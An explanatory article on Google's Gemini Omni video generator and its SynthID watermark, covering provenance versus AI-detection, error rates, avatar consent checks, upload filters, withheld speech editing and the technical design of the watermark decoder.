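# SynthID watermarking of Gemini Omni video and Google's 2026 expansion of content verification

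## What Google announced in May 2026 and how provenance works

Gemini Omni is a family of Google AI models that generate and edit video. Google presented it on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its yearly developer conference, and began releasing the first model, Gemini Omni Flash, the same day. Every Omni video carries an invisible SynthID watermark, a signal in a file's pixels or sound that people do not notice but matching software can read. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, develops the SynthID family of watermarks for AI-generated media. Google also announced at I/O that people would be able to check for SynthID watermarks in Google Search and the Chrome browser. Until then, the general public could check only in the Gemini app, Google's AI assistant.

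Both announcements concern provenance: information about where a piece of media came from and how people or software made and edited it.

### Gemini Omni Flash

Omni Flash takes any combination of text, images, audio and video as input and produces video with sound. A user can start from a written prompt, a drawing, a reference picture or phone footage. To edit the clip, the user types an instruction, gets a new version, and types the next instruction about that version. In one demonstration from Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*, the first instruction moves a violinist into a different setting and the second puts the camera over the violinist's shoulder.

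The model should keep people and scenery constant through a series of edits, but it sometimes fails. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists consistency across edits among the known limitations, along with complex motion and accurate text. Google also warned that a vague prompt could change parts of a video the user wanted to keep, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* (2026).

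Editing is the harder case for provenance. A clip can start as real footage and end up with one false element, and then the question "is this video AI?" has no clear yes-or-no answer.

At launch, clips could be up to ten seconds long. Google told reporters that the model could make longer ones, but that it had chosen the cap to make the tool easier to deploy to a broad consumer audience, eWeek reported. Paying subscribers got Omni Flash in the Gemini app and in Flow, Google's video-making studio. It was free on YouTube Shorts and in the YouTube Create editing app. Google held back the model's ability to change what people say in existing footage, and let users add their own voice to videos only through avatars, which are stored digital versions of themselves. Developers had to wait for the API, which lets other companies' software call the model. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview*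 gives 30 June 2026 as the release date of the preview version.

Two updates followed. Version 1.1, of 27 August, lets users extend a clip in ten-second steps to a maximum of 40 seconds and raise its resolution up to 4K, according to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* (2026). Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) announced version 1.2 on 5 November. This version generates 15 seconds of video in one go and costs 30% less.

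The launch post and the May model card mention no marking other than SynthID. On Omni's current product page, Google DeepMind states that videos from the Gemini app, Flow and YouTube carry both SynthID and Content Credentials, a signed record in the file's metadata. That list omits the API. Artlist's *Gemini Omni 1.1* (2026), a help page from a company that resells access to the model, says that all outputs carry both marks, which is weak evidence that API videos do too.

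### The verification announcement and SynthID's growth

Google's second announcement of 19 May, *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, had five main parts. Search gained SynthID checking that day, so users could ask about an image's origin through features such as Lens or Circle to Search. Chrome was to follow within weeks. The Gemini app began to read Content Credentials as well as SynthID, and Search and Chrome were due to do the same in the following months. Google also launched an AI Content Detection API for businesses on its cloud platform, which flags media from Google's models and from "other popular models". The API was open at first to a group of trusted partners. New partners, including OpenAI, were adding SynthID to media from their own generators.

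Gowal and Kohli (2023) announced SynthID on 29 August 2023, in *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*, as a beta version for a limited number of Google Cloud customers who used the image generator Imagen. Google later extended SynthID to audio, video and text. In May 2025 it gave early testers a website for checking content, which it announced in *SynthID Detector*. Digital Watch's *SynthID Detector aims to boost transparency in AI content* reported Google's claim that over 10 billion items had been marked by then. The total had passed 20 billion when Google brought image checking to the Gemini app later that year, according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. By May 2026 Google counted more than 100 billion marked images and videos, plus 60,000 years of marked audio.

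These totals show fast growth, but the rate is hard to calculate because the unit keeps changing. The 2025 announcements count all kinds of content, while the 2026 one counts images and videos. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), the main technical account of the system, counts "images and video frames". Omni produces 24 frames per second, according to Google's *Gemini Omni Flash*, so a ten-second clip could count as one video or 240 frames.

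Google reported only 50 million uses of verification in the Gemini app by the same date, roughly one for every 2,000 marked images and videos. The comparison is crude because marking began more than two years earlier and people also check files that carry no mark. Still, it helps explain why Google wanted the check in Search and Chrome, where people already come across pictures.

### Four ways to tell that a video is AI-made

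Suppose someone films a dry market square on a phone, asks Omni Flash to fill it with brown floodwater, and posts the ten-second result. Within an hour, copies are spreading in group chats with a caption saying the river has burst its banks. A viewer who doubts the caption can look for four kinds of evidence.

**Invisible watermark.** SynthID uses two neural networks. The encoder makes small changes to the finished picture, and the decoder later checks for them. Because the signal is in the picture itself, copying the video also copies the signal, and Gowal and colleagues trained the system to withstand everyday changes such as compression, resizing and cropping. If the decoder finds the mark in the flood clip, the viewer learns that an AI tool using SynthID made or edited the video. She does not learn who typed the prompt, or that the square is real and only the water is fake. If the decoder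 finds nothing, she learns very little, because the clip might come from a camera, from a generator that does not use SynthID, or from Omni through a copy too damaged to read.

**Signed metadata.** Content Credentials follow the standard of an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). They record a file's origin and edits, with a cryptographic signature that lets software detect later changes to the record. This is potentially the most informative of the four. If the phone signed the original footage and the editing tool kept that entry, the viewer could see that a camera captured the square and that an AI tool changed it afterwards. But the record is stored beside the picture in the file and is easy to lose. Gowal and colleagues note that software often strips metadata by accident and that anyone can easily remove it. A screen recording of the flood clip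 would not include the record. A missing record doesn't prove that footage is fake, because much genuine footage never had one.

SynthID is Google's own watermark, C2PA is a shared format for signed records, and a file can carry either without the other. People easily confuse these first two methods. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026), for instance, described SynthID as something OpenAI had adopted "under the C2PA open standard".

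A **visible mark** is a logo or caption on the picture that identifies it as AI-made. Viewers need no software to see it, and it is the only one of the four that reaches people who never thought to check. It is also the easiest to attack. Anyone reposting the flood clip can crop the logo out or paint over it, and Gowal and colleagues regard visible watermarks as ineffective in the age of deep learning. It is just as easy to discredit real flood footage by pasting an AI logo onto it.

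**AI classifier.** A classifier is software that guesses from statistical traces whether media is AI-made. It needs no watermark or cooperation from the generator's developer, so unlike the other three, it can in principle catch videos from tools that mark nothing. But it gives the viewer only an estimate. For the flood clip, she might get "probably AI" with no indication that Omni made it, and the real buildings behind the false water could well lower the estimate.

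Watermarks and C2PA metadata fail in different circumstances, so it makes sense to combine them, and Gowal and colleagues expect them to be used together. They also explored fingerprinting, in which the company stores a compact numerical summary of everything its models generate and compares a suspect file with that database. Fingerprinting tends to produce false matches, while watermarking tends to produce misses. The false matches multiply as the database grows, so the company would have to limit how long it keeps entries. Using both methods makes forgery harder, because a forger would need a file that carries the right watermark and resembles something in the database.

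### Provenance and detection are different questions

Gowal and colleagues argue that establishing provenance is "materially different" from detecting AI content, which is the focus of most public discussion. First, they say classifiers are generally less reliable than watermarks. This is an empirical claim and could change, although they expect origin to become harder to determine by detection alone as generators improve. Their second reason is that even a perfect classifier for AI-made video would not identify which company's model made it, which is usually where a complaint, correction or investigation has to start.

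Provenance also covers media made without AI. Google announced in the same May post that the camera app on its Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones would attach Content Credentials to video as it is recorded, and argued that identifying authentic, unedited content can matter as much as identifying AI content. A signed capture record is positive evidence that a recording is genuine, whereas a classifier can at best find nothing wrong with it.

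Provenance systems cover fewer files than classifiers do, because a watermark or signature exists only where the maker of the tool chose to add one. Someone who wants to deceive can therefore pick a generator that adds neither. A classifier can be run on any file but gives an uncertain result, while a watermark gives a much firmer result for only some files. DeepMind builds watermarks, so it is not a neutral judge, but this argument does not depend on trusting its test results.

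Neither approach establishes whether the river flooded, which is what the people in the group chat want to know. Suppose the clip were real footage of a flood in another town six years ago, posted with a false caption. A watermark decoder would find nothing and a good classifier would label the footage genuine, but the post would still be false. Content Credentials might help if they recorded when the scene was filmed and that record had survived.

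### True and false positives

Watermark decoders and classifiers can both miss items they should flag and flag items they shouldn't, and researchers measure the two errors separately. For a watermark, the true positive rate is the share of watermarked items that the decoder correctly flags. The false positive rate is the share of items without a watermark that it wrongly flags. Suppose a decoder flags 980 of 1,000 watermarked clips and 10 of 10,000 clips without a watermark. Its true positive rate is 98% and its false positive rate is 0.1%. These results are invented, but 0.1% is a realistic false positive rate. Gowal and colleagues fixed every system at that rate when they compared a version of SynthID with rival watermarks.

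They could fix it because a decoder computes a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a detection. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. A true positive rate alone is therefore nearly meaningless, because any decoder can reach 100% by flagging everything. The reader also needs to know the false positive rate at the same threshold and how the clips were altered before the test, since compression and cropping weaken the signal. Gowal and colleagues add that testers should use one threshold for all such changes, because a deployed decoder has only one, and that earlier studies' results looked too good because they neglected this. The decoder can also abstain on borderline scores, which limits both kinds of error but leaves some users without an answer.

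Even a false positive rate of 0.1% can produce many wrong flags when most of the videos scanned carry no watermark. If a platform scans a million videos and 10,000 carry the watermark, the decoder correctly flags 9,800 of them at the rates above. It also flags 990 of the other 990,000, so about one flag in eleven is wrong. If only 1,000 of the million carry the watermark, the decoder makes 980 correct flags and 999 false ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

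This is why Gowal and colleagues concentrate on false positive rates well below 1%. They expect decoders eventually to scan most of what people share on the web, which is far more files than anyone ever watermarks. The decoder also misses 200 videos on the platform with 10,000 marked ones. It gives these the same negative result as camera footage and AI videos from generators that do not use SynthID.

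## How Omni makes videos of real people and what limits it

Users can put a real person in an Omni video by recording an avatar of themselves and using it in a prompt, or by uploading a photo or video of someone. Google checks for permission with avatars, but with uploads it relies mostly on the user's word, backed by filters that refuse some images. People who have never used Omni will mostly appear through uploads, so they are protected mainly by the weaker checks.

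### How a user records an avatar

To create an avatar in the Gemini app, the user starts on a computer, scans a QR code with a phone and allows access to the camera and microphone, according to Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*. The user then slowly turns their head from side to side and reads out random numbers, according to Android Authority's *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone*. The eyes, nose and mouth must be visible, which rules out sunglasses and masks, and there should be no other voices or faces in the background, even in pictures. The avatar is ready seconds later. The user can then include it in a prompt by typing @ and their Google username, for example to request a video of the avatar singing with an orchestra.

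Gemini app avatars are for adults with a personal Google account and a paid Google AI plan. They work only in English, and Google does not offer them in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. An avatar from the Gemini app also works in Flow, but YouTube users have to record a separate one, according to Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar*.

eWeek reported that Nicole Brichtova, a director of product management at Google DeepMind, presented the spoken numbers as a safeguard against deepfakes. Someone who only has old footage of a victim will struggle to pass this liveness check because the footage won't contain the right numbers in the right order. The head turn similarly helps protect against still photos. A good enough live imitation of a face and voice might still pass, and Google's help pages don't include figures for how often the check stops an impostor.

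The check also does not seem to establish who the person is. Google tells users that it may use the recordings, sometimes with human reviewers, to verify that a real person is giving permission for an avatar of themselves, but it promises not to use them to identify anyone. This suggests that Google confirms that a live person cooperated but doesn't match that person to the name on the account. If so, the rule that account owners must record themselves depends largely on their honesty. A man could hand his phone to his girlfriend, tell her the numbers are for a voice filter, and end up with her avatar in his account, even though she never agreed to the videos he makes with it.

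The age limit has a similar weakness. Google tells account owners not to let minors record themselves, but its help pages don't mention any check that the person in the recording is an adult.

Users can withdraw their permission for new videos with an avatar by deleting the recordings, which also removes the face and voice data from Google's systems. Videos they have already made and published remain until they delete them in the app or service where they appear. Deleting a YouTube avatar is a separate step. Google automatically deletes recordings in the Google Account that nobody has used for three years. Only the account holder can choose to delete any of this, so the girlfriend in the example could not delete her own face data.

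Google added avatars to Google Vids, its video editor, in July 2026. Android Authority's *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker* (2026) reported that account holders can make avatars only of themselves. But Google says users create an avatar by uploading a selfie and a short voice recording, and the avatar then speaks whatever they type. If Vids accepts existing files, this is a weaker check than a live recording, because photos and voice clips of other people are easy to get.

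### What users can upload

The Gemini app accepts up to five images and one video per request, according to Google's *Generate videos with Gemini Apps*. Users must have the rights to the images they upload, must respect other people's privacy, and must not make or share videos to deceive, harass or harm anyone. Google can close the accounts of people who break these rules. The page describes no step at which the person in the picture gives permission. A user can also have the rights to an image without the subject's consent. A wedding photographer, for example, may own the copyright in pictures of guests who never agreed to appear in an AI video.

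Developers who use the API work under a slightly different set of limits, which Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash* lists.

| | Gemini app | API |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of other adults | Allowed, if the user has the rights and respects privacy | Allowed, subject to safety filters |
| Photos of public figures | No separate rule on the help page | No uploads of "certain recognizable people" |
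| Photos of minors | No separate rule on the help page | Not in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK |
| Videos to edit | Not in the EEA, Switzerland, the UK or some US states | Not in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK; ten seconds at most |
| Voices | The user's own, through an avatar | No voice editing and no uploaded voice samples |

Even where the Gemini app column has gaps, Google runs automated checks and may remove a video, or decline to make it, if it detects a possible policy violation. The API also filters both the prompt and the finished video, and its filters vary by region. The rule on minors implies that outside Europe the API accepts photos of children, as long as the request passes those filters.

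Google does not say which recognisable people it means. *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a post by Xerost on Google's developer forum, describes a developer's attempt to build a service that puts fans in short videos with a celebrity. The developer had a signed licence from the artist and the artist's agency that covered AI-generated video, but Google's cloud platform rejected the artist's photo before generation began, with an error message about "prominent individuals". The developer asked whether a contract or a review could lift the block. The only reply suggested contacting a sales representative or trying another forum.

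This one complaint about the preview version is little evidence of how reliable the filter is, but it does show that the filter did not take permission into account. Software can recognise a famous face, but it can't tell from a photo whether the person has consented. A filter like this can therefore refuse a singer who has agreed to appear and accept a picture of a neighbour who hasn't.

In the Gemini app, people in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK can neither record an avatar nor upload a video for editing, but Google lists no such restriction on photos. Avatars have the strongest consent check and photos have hardly any, so these users are left with a method that gives less protection to the person shown. Google doesn't explain the avatar restriction, but it notes that some jurisdictions may treat face and voice recordings as biometric data, which could be part of the reason. A photo used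 only to generate a clip may raise fewer legal problems for Google.

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy applies to the model in every product, including Flow and YouTube. In the model card, Google DeepMind cites the policy's bans on sexually explicit, hateful and misleading uses, among others. YouTube has additional rules and tools because its users can insert themselves into other people's Shorts. People can enrol in its likeness detection to find altered videos of their own face. The API does not accept YouTube videos as source material.

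### What reviewers made with it

The most useful evidence for Flow is a test by a reviewer at The Verge. In *Google’s new anything-to-anything AI model is wild*, Johnson (2026) started with a selfie video in which she kept a neutral expression, and asked Omni to show her eating a plate of spaghetti, sitting in an airplane seat, and biting into a baguette in front of the Eiffel Tower. She showed the spaghetti clip to her husband, who knew she was testing an AI video tool but not which part of the scene was generated. He believed she had sat in front of a camera and eaten pasta, and found nothing odd except a bowl he didn't recognise.

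Johnson found more flaws. The clink of the fork against the bowl sounded too manufactured to her, and the same woman appeared twice in the background of the airplane clip. A couple of the Eiffel Tower clips looked slightly cartoonish. In the most convincing one, the generated Johnson turned her head to reveal a ponytail, which gave the clip away to her, though she suspected no one else would catch it. Omni had more trouble with her child's stuffed deer, a test that PetaPixel's *Google’s New Gemini Omni AI Video Model Can Do Crazy Things* (2026) also covered. When she told Omni to remove antlers that the toy doesn't have, it removed them from one scene and added them to all the others.

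The experiment had one viewer and one clip, which Johnson had chosen, with no genuine clip for comparison, so it can't be used to estimate how often Omni fools people. Still, it was in some ways a hard test for Omni. The husband had seen her face nearly every day for a decade and had a reason to be suspicious, advantages that a stranger scrolling past the same clip wouldn't have.

The clips were also cheap, at a little under a dollar each, including the failures. Johnson's plan cost $20 a month and came with 1,000 credits, and she had 145 left after about 20 clips and a few edits.

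None of the avatar safeguards applied to the spaghetti clip. Johnson uploaded an ordinary video, and she mentions no step where she had to read out numbers or prove that the face was hers. Brichtova's answer to the deepfake problem does not cover this method, which fooled Johnson's husband. Consent was not an issue because Johnson filmed herself, but nothing in her account suggests that Flow could have distinguished her video from one of someone else.

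A reviewer at Android Authority tried the avatar feature in the Gemini app. He found his clone "shockingly similar" to himself and thought the voice sounded like him too. The video still looked AI-made to him, but he wasn't sure his mother would notice. He was guessing at her reaction, whereas Johnson showed her clip to a viewer. The voice match is the more important finding here because Google only lets users copy their own voice through avatars.

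### Speech editing

Google DeepMind's May model card confirms that Omni Flash can edit speech in existing footage and that the company is restricting this while it works out how to offer it "safely and responsibly". Google's launch post gives much the same explanation. Neither document names the harm Google has in mind.

One likely reason is that a very small change to someone's speech can do a lot of damage. Suppose a mayor records a short statement that a bridge is safe to cross. Someone who could edit her speech would need to change only one word, leaving her face, the office and most of the sentence real. Viewers would find few signs of a fake, and, as with the flood clip, the SynthID watermark would not show them which part was false.

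Some launch coverage confused avatars with speech editing. The Next Web wrote in its headline that Google had held back avatar mode, but correctly reported in the article that Google had launched avatars and withheld speech editing.

The restriction was still in place at the end of October 2026, when Google's developer guide listed voice editing as unsupported. Google had also extended it to a new feature in version 1.1, which can continue an uploaded video beyond its last frame. According to the guide, if someone is talking in the uploaded video, the continuation cannot add dialogue. Otherwise, a user could easily get around the ban by leaving the mayor's statement unchanged and having her add another sentence. Nangia's November summary of version 1.2 does not mention speech.

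Omni can still produce speech in clips it generates, and developers can add dialogue when they extend those clips. The guide does not specify whether they can do this when the first clip started from a photo of a real person. If they can, a developer could turn a photo into a talking video without editing recorded speech. The voice would be invented, because the API accepts no voice samples and ignores the sound in reference videos. People who know the subject would probably notice, but strangers don't know what most private individuals sound like.

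### What Google has published about safety testing

In the May model card, Google DeepMind lists four kinds of safety work on Omni Flash. Staff ran automated and human evaluations during and after training. Specialists from outside the development team tried to make the model break the rules (red teaming), and automated systems did the same on a larger scale. The model also went through ethics and safety reviews before release. The work focused on deliberate misuse and on harmful results from innocent requests. The protections listed are more varied captions in the training data, filters in the released products, and SynthID.

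The card contains no results from any of this. It does not report how many attempts the red teams made, how many succeeded, or whether any involved real people. It also gives no error rate for the filters, which can let through a humiliating video of a classmate or block a singer who has licensed her own face. Outsiders therefore have to judge the filters from anecdotes like Xerost's.

Google DeepMind also postponed the capability results, which would cover editing and video generation from text, images and other references. It promised to share them when it released the model to developers, and that release came on 30 June. Agentpedia, a developer guide that records an August update to the card, still describes the card's account of the model's abilities as qualitative and lists the lack of public benchmarks as an open question. Good capability scores would not mean that the people shown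 in the videos are protected, because a model that keeps faces more consistent also makes more convincing fakes.

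## How SynthID adds a watermark and reads it back

Most of what Google has published about how SynthID works concerns still images. Gowal and colleagues described the image version in October 2025, with formulas and test results, and made only a few remarks about video. Their account is still the best guide to how SynthID watermarks an Omni clip, because Google DeepMind based its video watermark on the image method.

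### From finished picture to marked copy

SynthID's encoder adds the watermark after the generator has finished, and the user receives the marked copy. The file someone later uploads to a checking tool might be a screenshot of that copy, or a version a messaging app has shrunk and compressed.

The decoder needs neither the original picture nor the prompt, which researchers call blind watermarking. This suits the viewer who gets the flood clip in a group chat, since she has only the clip, but it makes the engineering harder. With the original, software could subtract one picture from the other and examine the difference. Without it, the encoder has to make changes that the decoder can recognise in any picture, whether it shows a market square, a face or a cartoon.

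The pattern also varies with the picture. Gowal and colleagues trained the encoder to tie each watermark to the content it marks, so that a forger can't easily copy it from one picture to another.

### Why DeepMind marks after generation

The main alternative is to add the watermark during generation. Many image and video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. A developer can build a secret pattern into that noise. To check a picture, software runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the pattern.

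Some of these schemes are provably lossless, meaning that the watermark doesn't reduce picture quality. SynthID isn't lossless, because its encoder always alters a finished picture. Gowal and colleagues accept this as the main drawback of their approach, but found that they could make the changes so small that even expert users essentially couldn't see them. They also point out that marking during generation can make a model's output less varied, which is very hard to test for.

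Their main reason for marking afterwards is that Google has many generators and keeps replacing them. If each model had its own kind of watermark, Google would have to run many detectors on every file or train one detector to cover them all. An encoder that accepts any finished picture avoids this, which is very useful to a company that released three versions of Omni Flash in under six months. Engineers can also debug, update or switch off the encoder without touching the generator, and Google can offer it to other companies without giving them access to its models.

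Adding the watermark afterwards takes extra time, which Gowal and colleagues aim to keep to a single-digit percentage of generation time. An image has to be complete before the encoder can start, but much of the marking for video and audio can happen while the model is still generating. Reading speed matters more, because if decoders scan most of what people share online, as DeepMind expects, running a diffusion model backwards for every check would take a lot of computing power.

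*SKeDA* (2026), which proposes marking videos during generation, disputes this case for video. It argues that altering completed frames often causes visible flaws, and that traditional methods struggle to be both invisible and durable. It also says that methods for marking images during generation fail on video when frames change order or timing, or when compression stores one frame as differences from another, because the software can no longer match each frame to the right part of the watermark. Its proposed fix gives every frame a rearranged version of one shared sequence, so the software can combine frames without knowing their order.

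Both teams are defending their own designs, and neither argument shows which would work better on Omni. But DeepMind's reasons are largely practical, and they still apply even if a watermark built into one model would look slightly better.

### Training and the trade-off

DeepMind trains the encoder and decoder together. Gowal and colleagues write the basic goal as:

$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_X}\big[\ell(g(f(x)), +1) + \ell(g(x), -1)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, f(x)) \le \epsilon$$

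- $x$ is a picture, drawn from $P_X$, the range of pictures the system should handle.
- $f$ is the encoder, so $f(x)$ is the marked copy.
- $g$ is the decoder, which answers $+1$ for "marked" and $-1$ for "not marked".
- $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pictures.
- $d$ measures how different two pictures look, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed.

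Training adjusts both networks ($\min_{f,g}$) to minimise the average penalty while keeping each marked copy close to its original. Gowal and colleagues chose not to limit $P_X$ to the output of particular generators. This makes the watermark somewhat worse for any one model than a specialised version would be, but it should also work on future models.

A watermark that worked only on untouched files would be of little use, so the next version of the goal adds everyday damage:

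$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_X,\, \tau \sim P_T}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))), +1) + \ell(g(\tau(x)), -1)\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a random change, such as a crop or compression, drawn from $P_T$, a collection of changes that preserve the picture's meaning. The limit on visible difference stays the same, but the decoder must now give the right answer after the change, for both marked and unmarked pictures.

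The watermark can also carry a payload, a string of bits that adds information beyond the fact that the watermark is present:

$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_X,\, c \sim U,\, \tau \sim P_T}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x, c))), c)\big]$$

The payload $c$ has $C$ bits, each written as $+1$ or $-1$, and $U$ means that training picks every possible payload equally often. The encoder now takes the picture and the payload, and the decoder has to recover the payload. The same visibility limit applies.

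These goals conflict. A larger $\epsilon$ allows a stronger signal, which survives more damage and can hold more bits, but people are more likely to see it. With $\epsilon$ fixed, a longer payload makes each bit harder to recover after compression or cropping. For example, StegaStamp, an older system that Gowal and colleagues tested, withstood several kinds of damage extremely well, but raters found more flaws in its pictures than in those of any other system.

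The balance also depends on the picture. Small changes are easier to hide in rippling water than in a plain logo, a slow colour gradient or pixel art. To keep the watermark invisible even in these harder pictures, DeepMind would have to make it weaker overall. It could instead leave them unmarked. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that DeepMind does this, but Gowal and colleagues say only that it is an option. Google's stated policy is that every Omni video carries the watermark.

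Computing requirements also limit the encoder. At a higher resolution, it could make an equally durable signal less visible, but it would run more slowly. Gowal and colleagues chose a lower resolution for efficiency, and then had to make sure that resizing pictures for the encoder did not add flaws.

### How people judge whether the mark is invisible

Gowal and colleagues found that software can't reliably measure what people notice, although the formulas use $d$ as if it could. Standard measures compare pixels or image structure and can miss a small but obvious blemish. Two rival systems, VideoSeal-0.0 and TrustMark-Q, scored well on these measures but poorly with human raters.

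DeepMind therefore used two kinds of human test. During development, team members looked at the original and the marked copy side by side, in random order, and guessed which was marked. The team usually aimed for a success rate between 40% and 60%, close to chance. The test was demanding because the testers could zoom in, knew what earlier versions of the watermark looked like, and included pictures they knew were hard to mark.

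Outside raters saw one picture at a time, marked or unmarked, and looked for flaws, which is closer to how people ordinarily view pictures. For each watermarking system, Gowal and colleagues collected 5,000 ratings of marked pictures and 5,000 of unmarked ones, based on 1,000 images from Google's Imagen generator. They added ten pictures with obvious flaws and excluded raters who spotted fewer than 70% of them.

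The unmarked pictures are needed for comparison because AI images already have plenty of flaws. If raters find flaws in 20% of the unmarked pictures and 25% of the marked ones, the watermark added visible flaws to at least 5% of the pictures. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partner companies, had the smallest increase in flawed pictures of the systems tested.

Gowal and colleagues call a watermark invisible if the two rates don't differ by a statistically significant amount. This is a reasonable working rule, but passing it doesn't show that the watermark has no effect. If raters found flaws in a fifth of the unmarked pictures, a study of this size could easily miss an increase of one percentage point.

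The raters also saw only still images. In a video, changes too faint to notice in one frame might show up as flicker if they varied from frame to frame. DeepMind describes its video watermark as imperceptible but has not published a comparable rater study for video.

### Why presence and payload are separate

A decoder could detect the watermark by reading the payload bits, comparing them with the expected payload and reporting a watermark if enough of them match. Several rival systems work this way, but the method requires knowing which payload to expect. That is awkward when different models and companies use different payloads.

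SynthID produces a score for whether any watermark is present, separate from the payload. A badly damaged file can therefore be identified as watermarked even if its payload is unreadable, and a tool that only checks for a watermark can skip reading the payload. The separate score was also slightly more accurate. In the harshest tests, SynthID-O detected 99.72% of watermarked images using this score, compared with about 98.9% when Gowal and colleagues counted matching bits.

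They measure payload recovery in two ways:

$$\text{bit accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\Big[\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(g_i(\tau(f(x,c)))) = c_i\big]\Big]$$

$$\text{code accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(g_i(\tau(f(x,c)))) = c_i \text{ for every } i\big]\Big]$$

In both formulas, $c_i$ is the $i$-th bit of the payload, and $g_i$ is the decoder's score for that bit. The sign of the score is the decoder's reading of the bit. $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Bit accuracy is the share of bits that the decoder reads correctly, and code accuracy is the share of pictures for which it reads the whole payload correctly.

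A decoder can read nearly every bit correctly and still often fail to recover the whole message. SynthID-O carries 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image. If the decoder read each bit correctly 99% of the time and errors were independent, it would recover all 136 bits in only about 25% of images ($0.99^{136} \approx 0.25$). A system that has to identify a source reliably therefore can't use every bit for new information, but it can use some for redundancy so that a few misread bits don't change the message.

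Google can use the payload to distinguish between its models or between the companies that use its watermarking service. In principle, a payload could also identify a user. Gowal and colleagues discuss a rival design that gives each user a number, and 136 bits would leave ample room for one even with a lot of redundancy. But Google has not disclosed what the payload in an Omni video contains, and the available space is not evidence that it tracks individuals this way. A member of the public would not see a user number, since the results page of the SynthID Detector website reports whether the detector found a watermark and, for video and audio, in which segments (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*).

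### From a score to yes, no or uncertain

Gowal and colleagues call the decoder's threshold $\kappa$ (kappa). Their definitions of the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) amount to:

$$\text{TPR} = \Pr\big[g_\kappa(\tau(f(x))) = +1\big] \qquad \text{FPR} = \Pr\big[g_\kappa(\bar{x}) = +1\big]$$

Here $\Pr$ means probability, $g_\kappa$ is the decoder's output at threshold $\kappa$, and $\bar{x}$ is a picture without a watermark. After training, DeepMind sets the threshold to reach a chosen false positive rate.

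One way to find that threshold is to assume that the decoder reads random bits from an unmarked picture, as if it were tossing fair coins, and to calculate how often enough of them would match by chance. Earlier research had already shown that the bits don't usually behave like that. Gowal and colleagues instead compare each new file with real examples that they kept out of training. They use two sets of $n$ pictures, one unmarked and one marked, and calculate a p-value for each:

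$$\rho_k(x) = \frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[(2k-1)\,s(x) \ge (2k-1)\,s(x_i^{(k)})\big]}{n+1}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the decoder's detection score for the new file, $k$ is 0 for the set of unmarked examples and 1 for the set of marked ones, and $x_i^{(k)}$ is the $i$-th example in that set. The factor $(2k-1)$ only reverses the comparison when $k=0$. So $\rho_0$ is roughly the share of unmarked examples that score at least as high as the new file, and $\rho_1$ is roughly the share of marked examples that score no higher than it.

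A very small $\rho_0$ means that the file scores too high to pass as unmarked. A very small $\rho_1$ means that it scores too low to pass as marked. Suppose the operator has 9,999 examples of each kind and treats any value up to 0.001 as very small. Three invented files could come out like this:

| | Unmarked examples scoring at least as high | $\rho_0$ | Marked examples scoring no higher | $\rho_1$ | Answer |
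|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File A | 4 | 0.0005 | 2,999 | 0.3 | Yes |
| File B | 199 | 0.02 | 39 | 0.004 | Uncertain |
| File C | 4,999 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0001 | No |

File B would be either an unmarked picture with an unusually high score or a marked one with an unusually low score. A decoder that had to choose would risk either a false detection or a missed watermark. If the decoder abstains on such files, the operator can keep both error rates below a chosen limit, though a stricter limit means more abstentions.

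The method also needs enough unmarked pictures as examples. With $n$ examples, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a false positive rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 examples. The guarantee holds only while new files resemble the examples. Gowal and colleagues can add damaged copies of the same pictures to the sets, which makes the test more realistic but doubles the guaranteed limit on the error rate, although they never saw the actual rate rise.

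The decoder can test the payload in a similar way, by calculating p-values for each bit and checking which known payloads fit. If damage leaves several that fit, the decoder can leave the payload unidentified. A long list of candidates is also a useful sign that someone has altered the file.

DeepMind can update the example sets and the decoder at any time. It can change the encoder much less freely, because the decoder has to keep recognising files marked by older versions. Google updated its detector in October 2026, after the fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that the detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't.

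### What Google has disclosed about video

Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) is the clearest public description of the video watermark, but it predates Omni by two years. It describes embedding a watermark in the pixels of every frame of videos from Veo, an earlier Google model, using a technique inspired by the image version. Omni probably uses a descendant of the same method, since its model card names SynthID as the watermarking tool, but this is an inference.

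SynthID adds a separate watermark to sound. Google DeepMind's *SynthID*, a product page from the same period, describes the method for music from Google's Lyria model. The software converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a picture of how the frequencies change over time. It adds the watermark to that picture and converts the marked spectrogram back into sound. Google has not confirmed that Omni's speech and sound effects go through the same steps.

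Google checks a video's sound and picture separately. When it announced video checking in the Gemini app, it gave the example of a file with a watermark in the sound between 10 and 20 seconds and none in the picture. This result could come from real footage with an AI-generated soundtrack.

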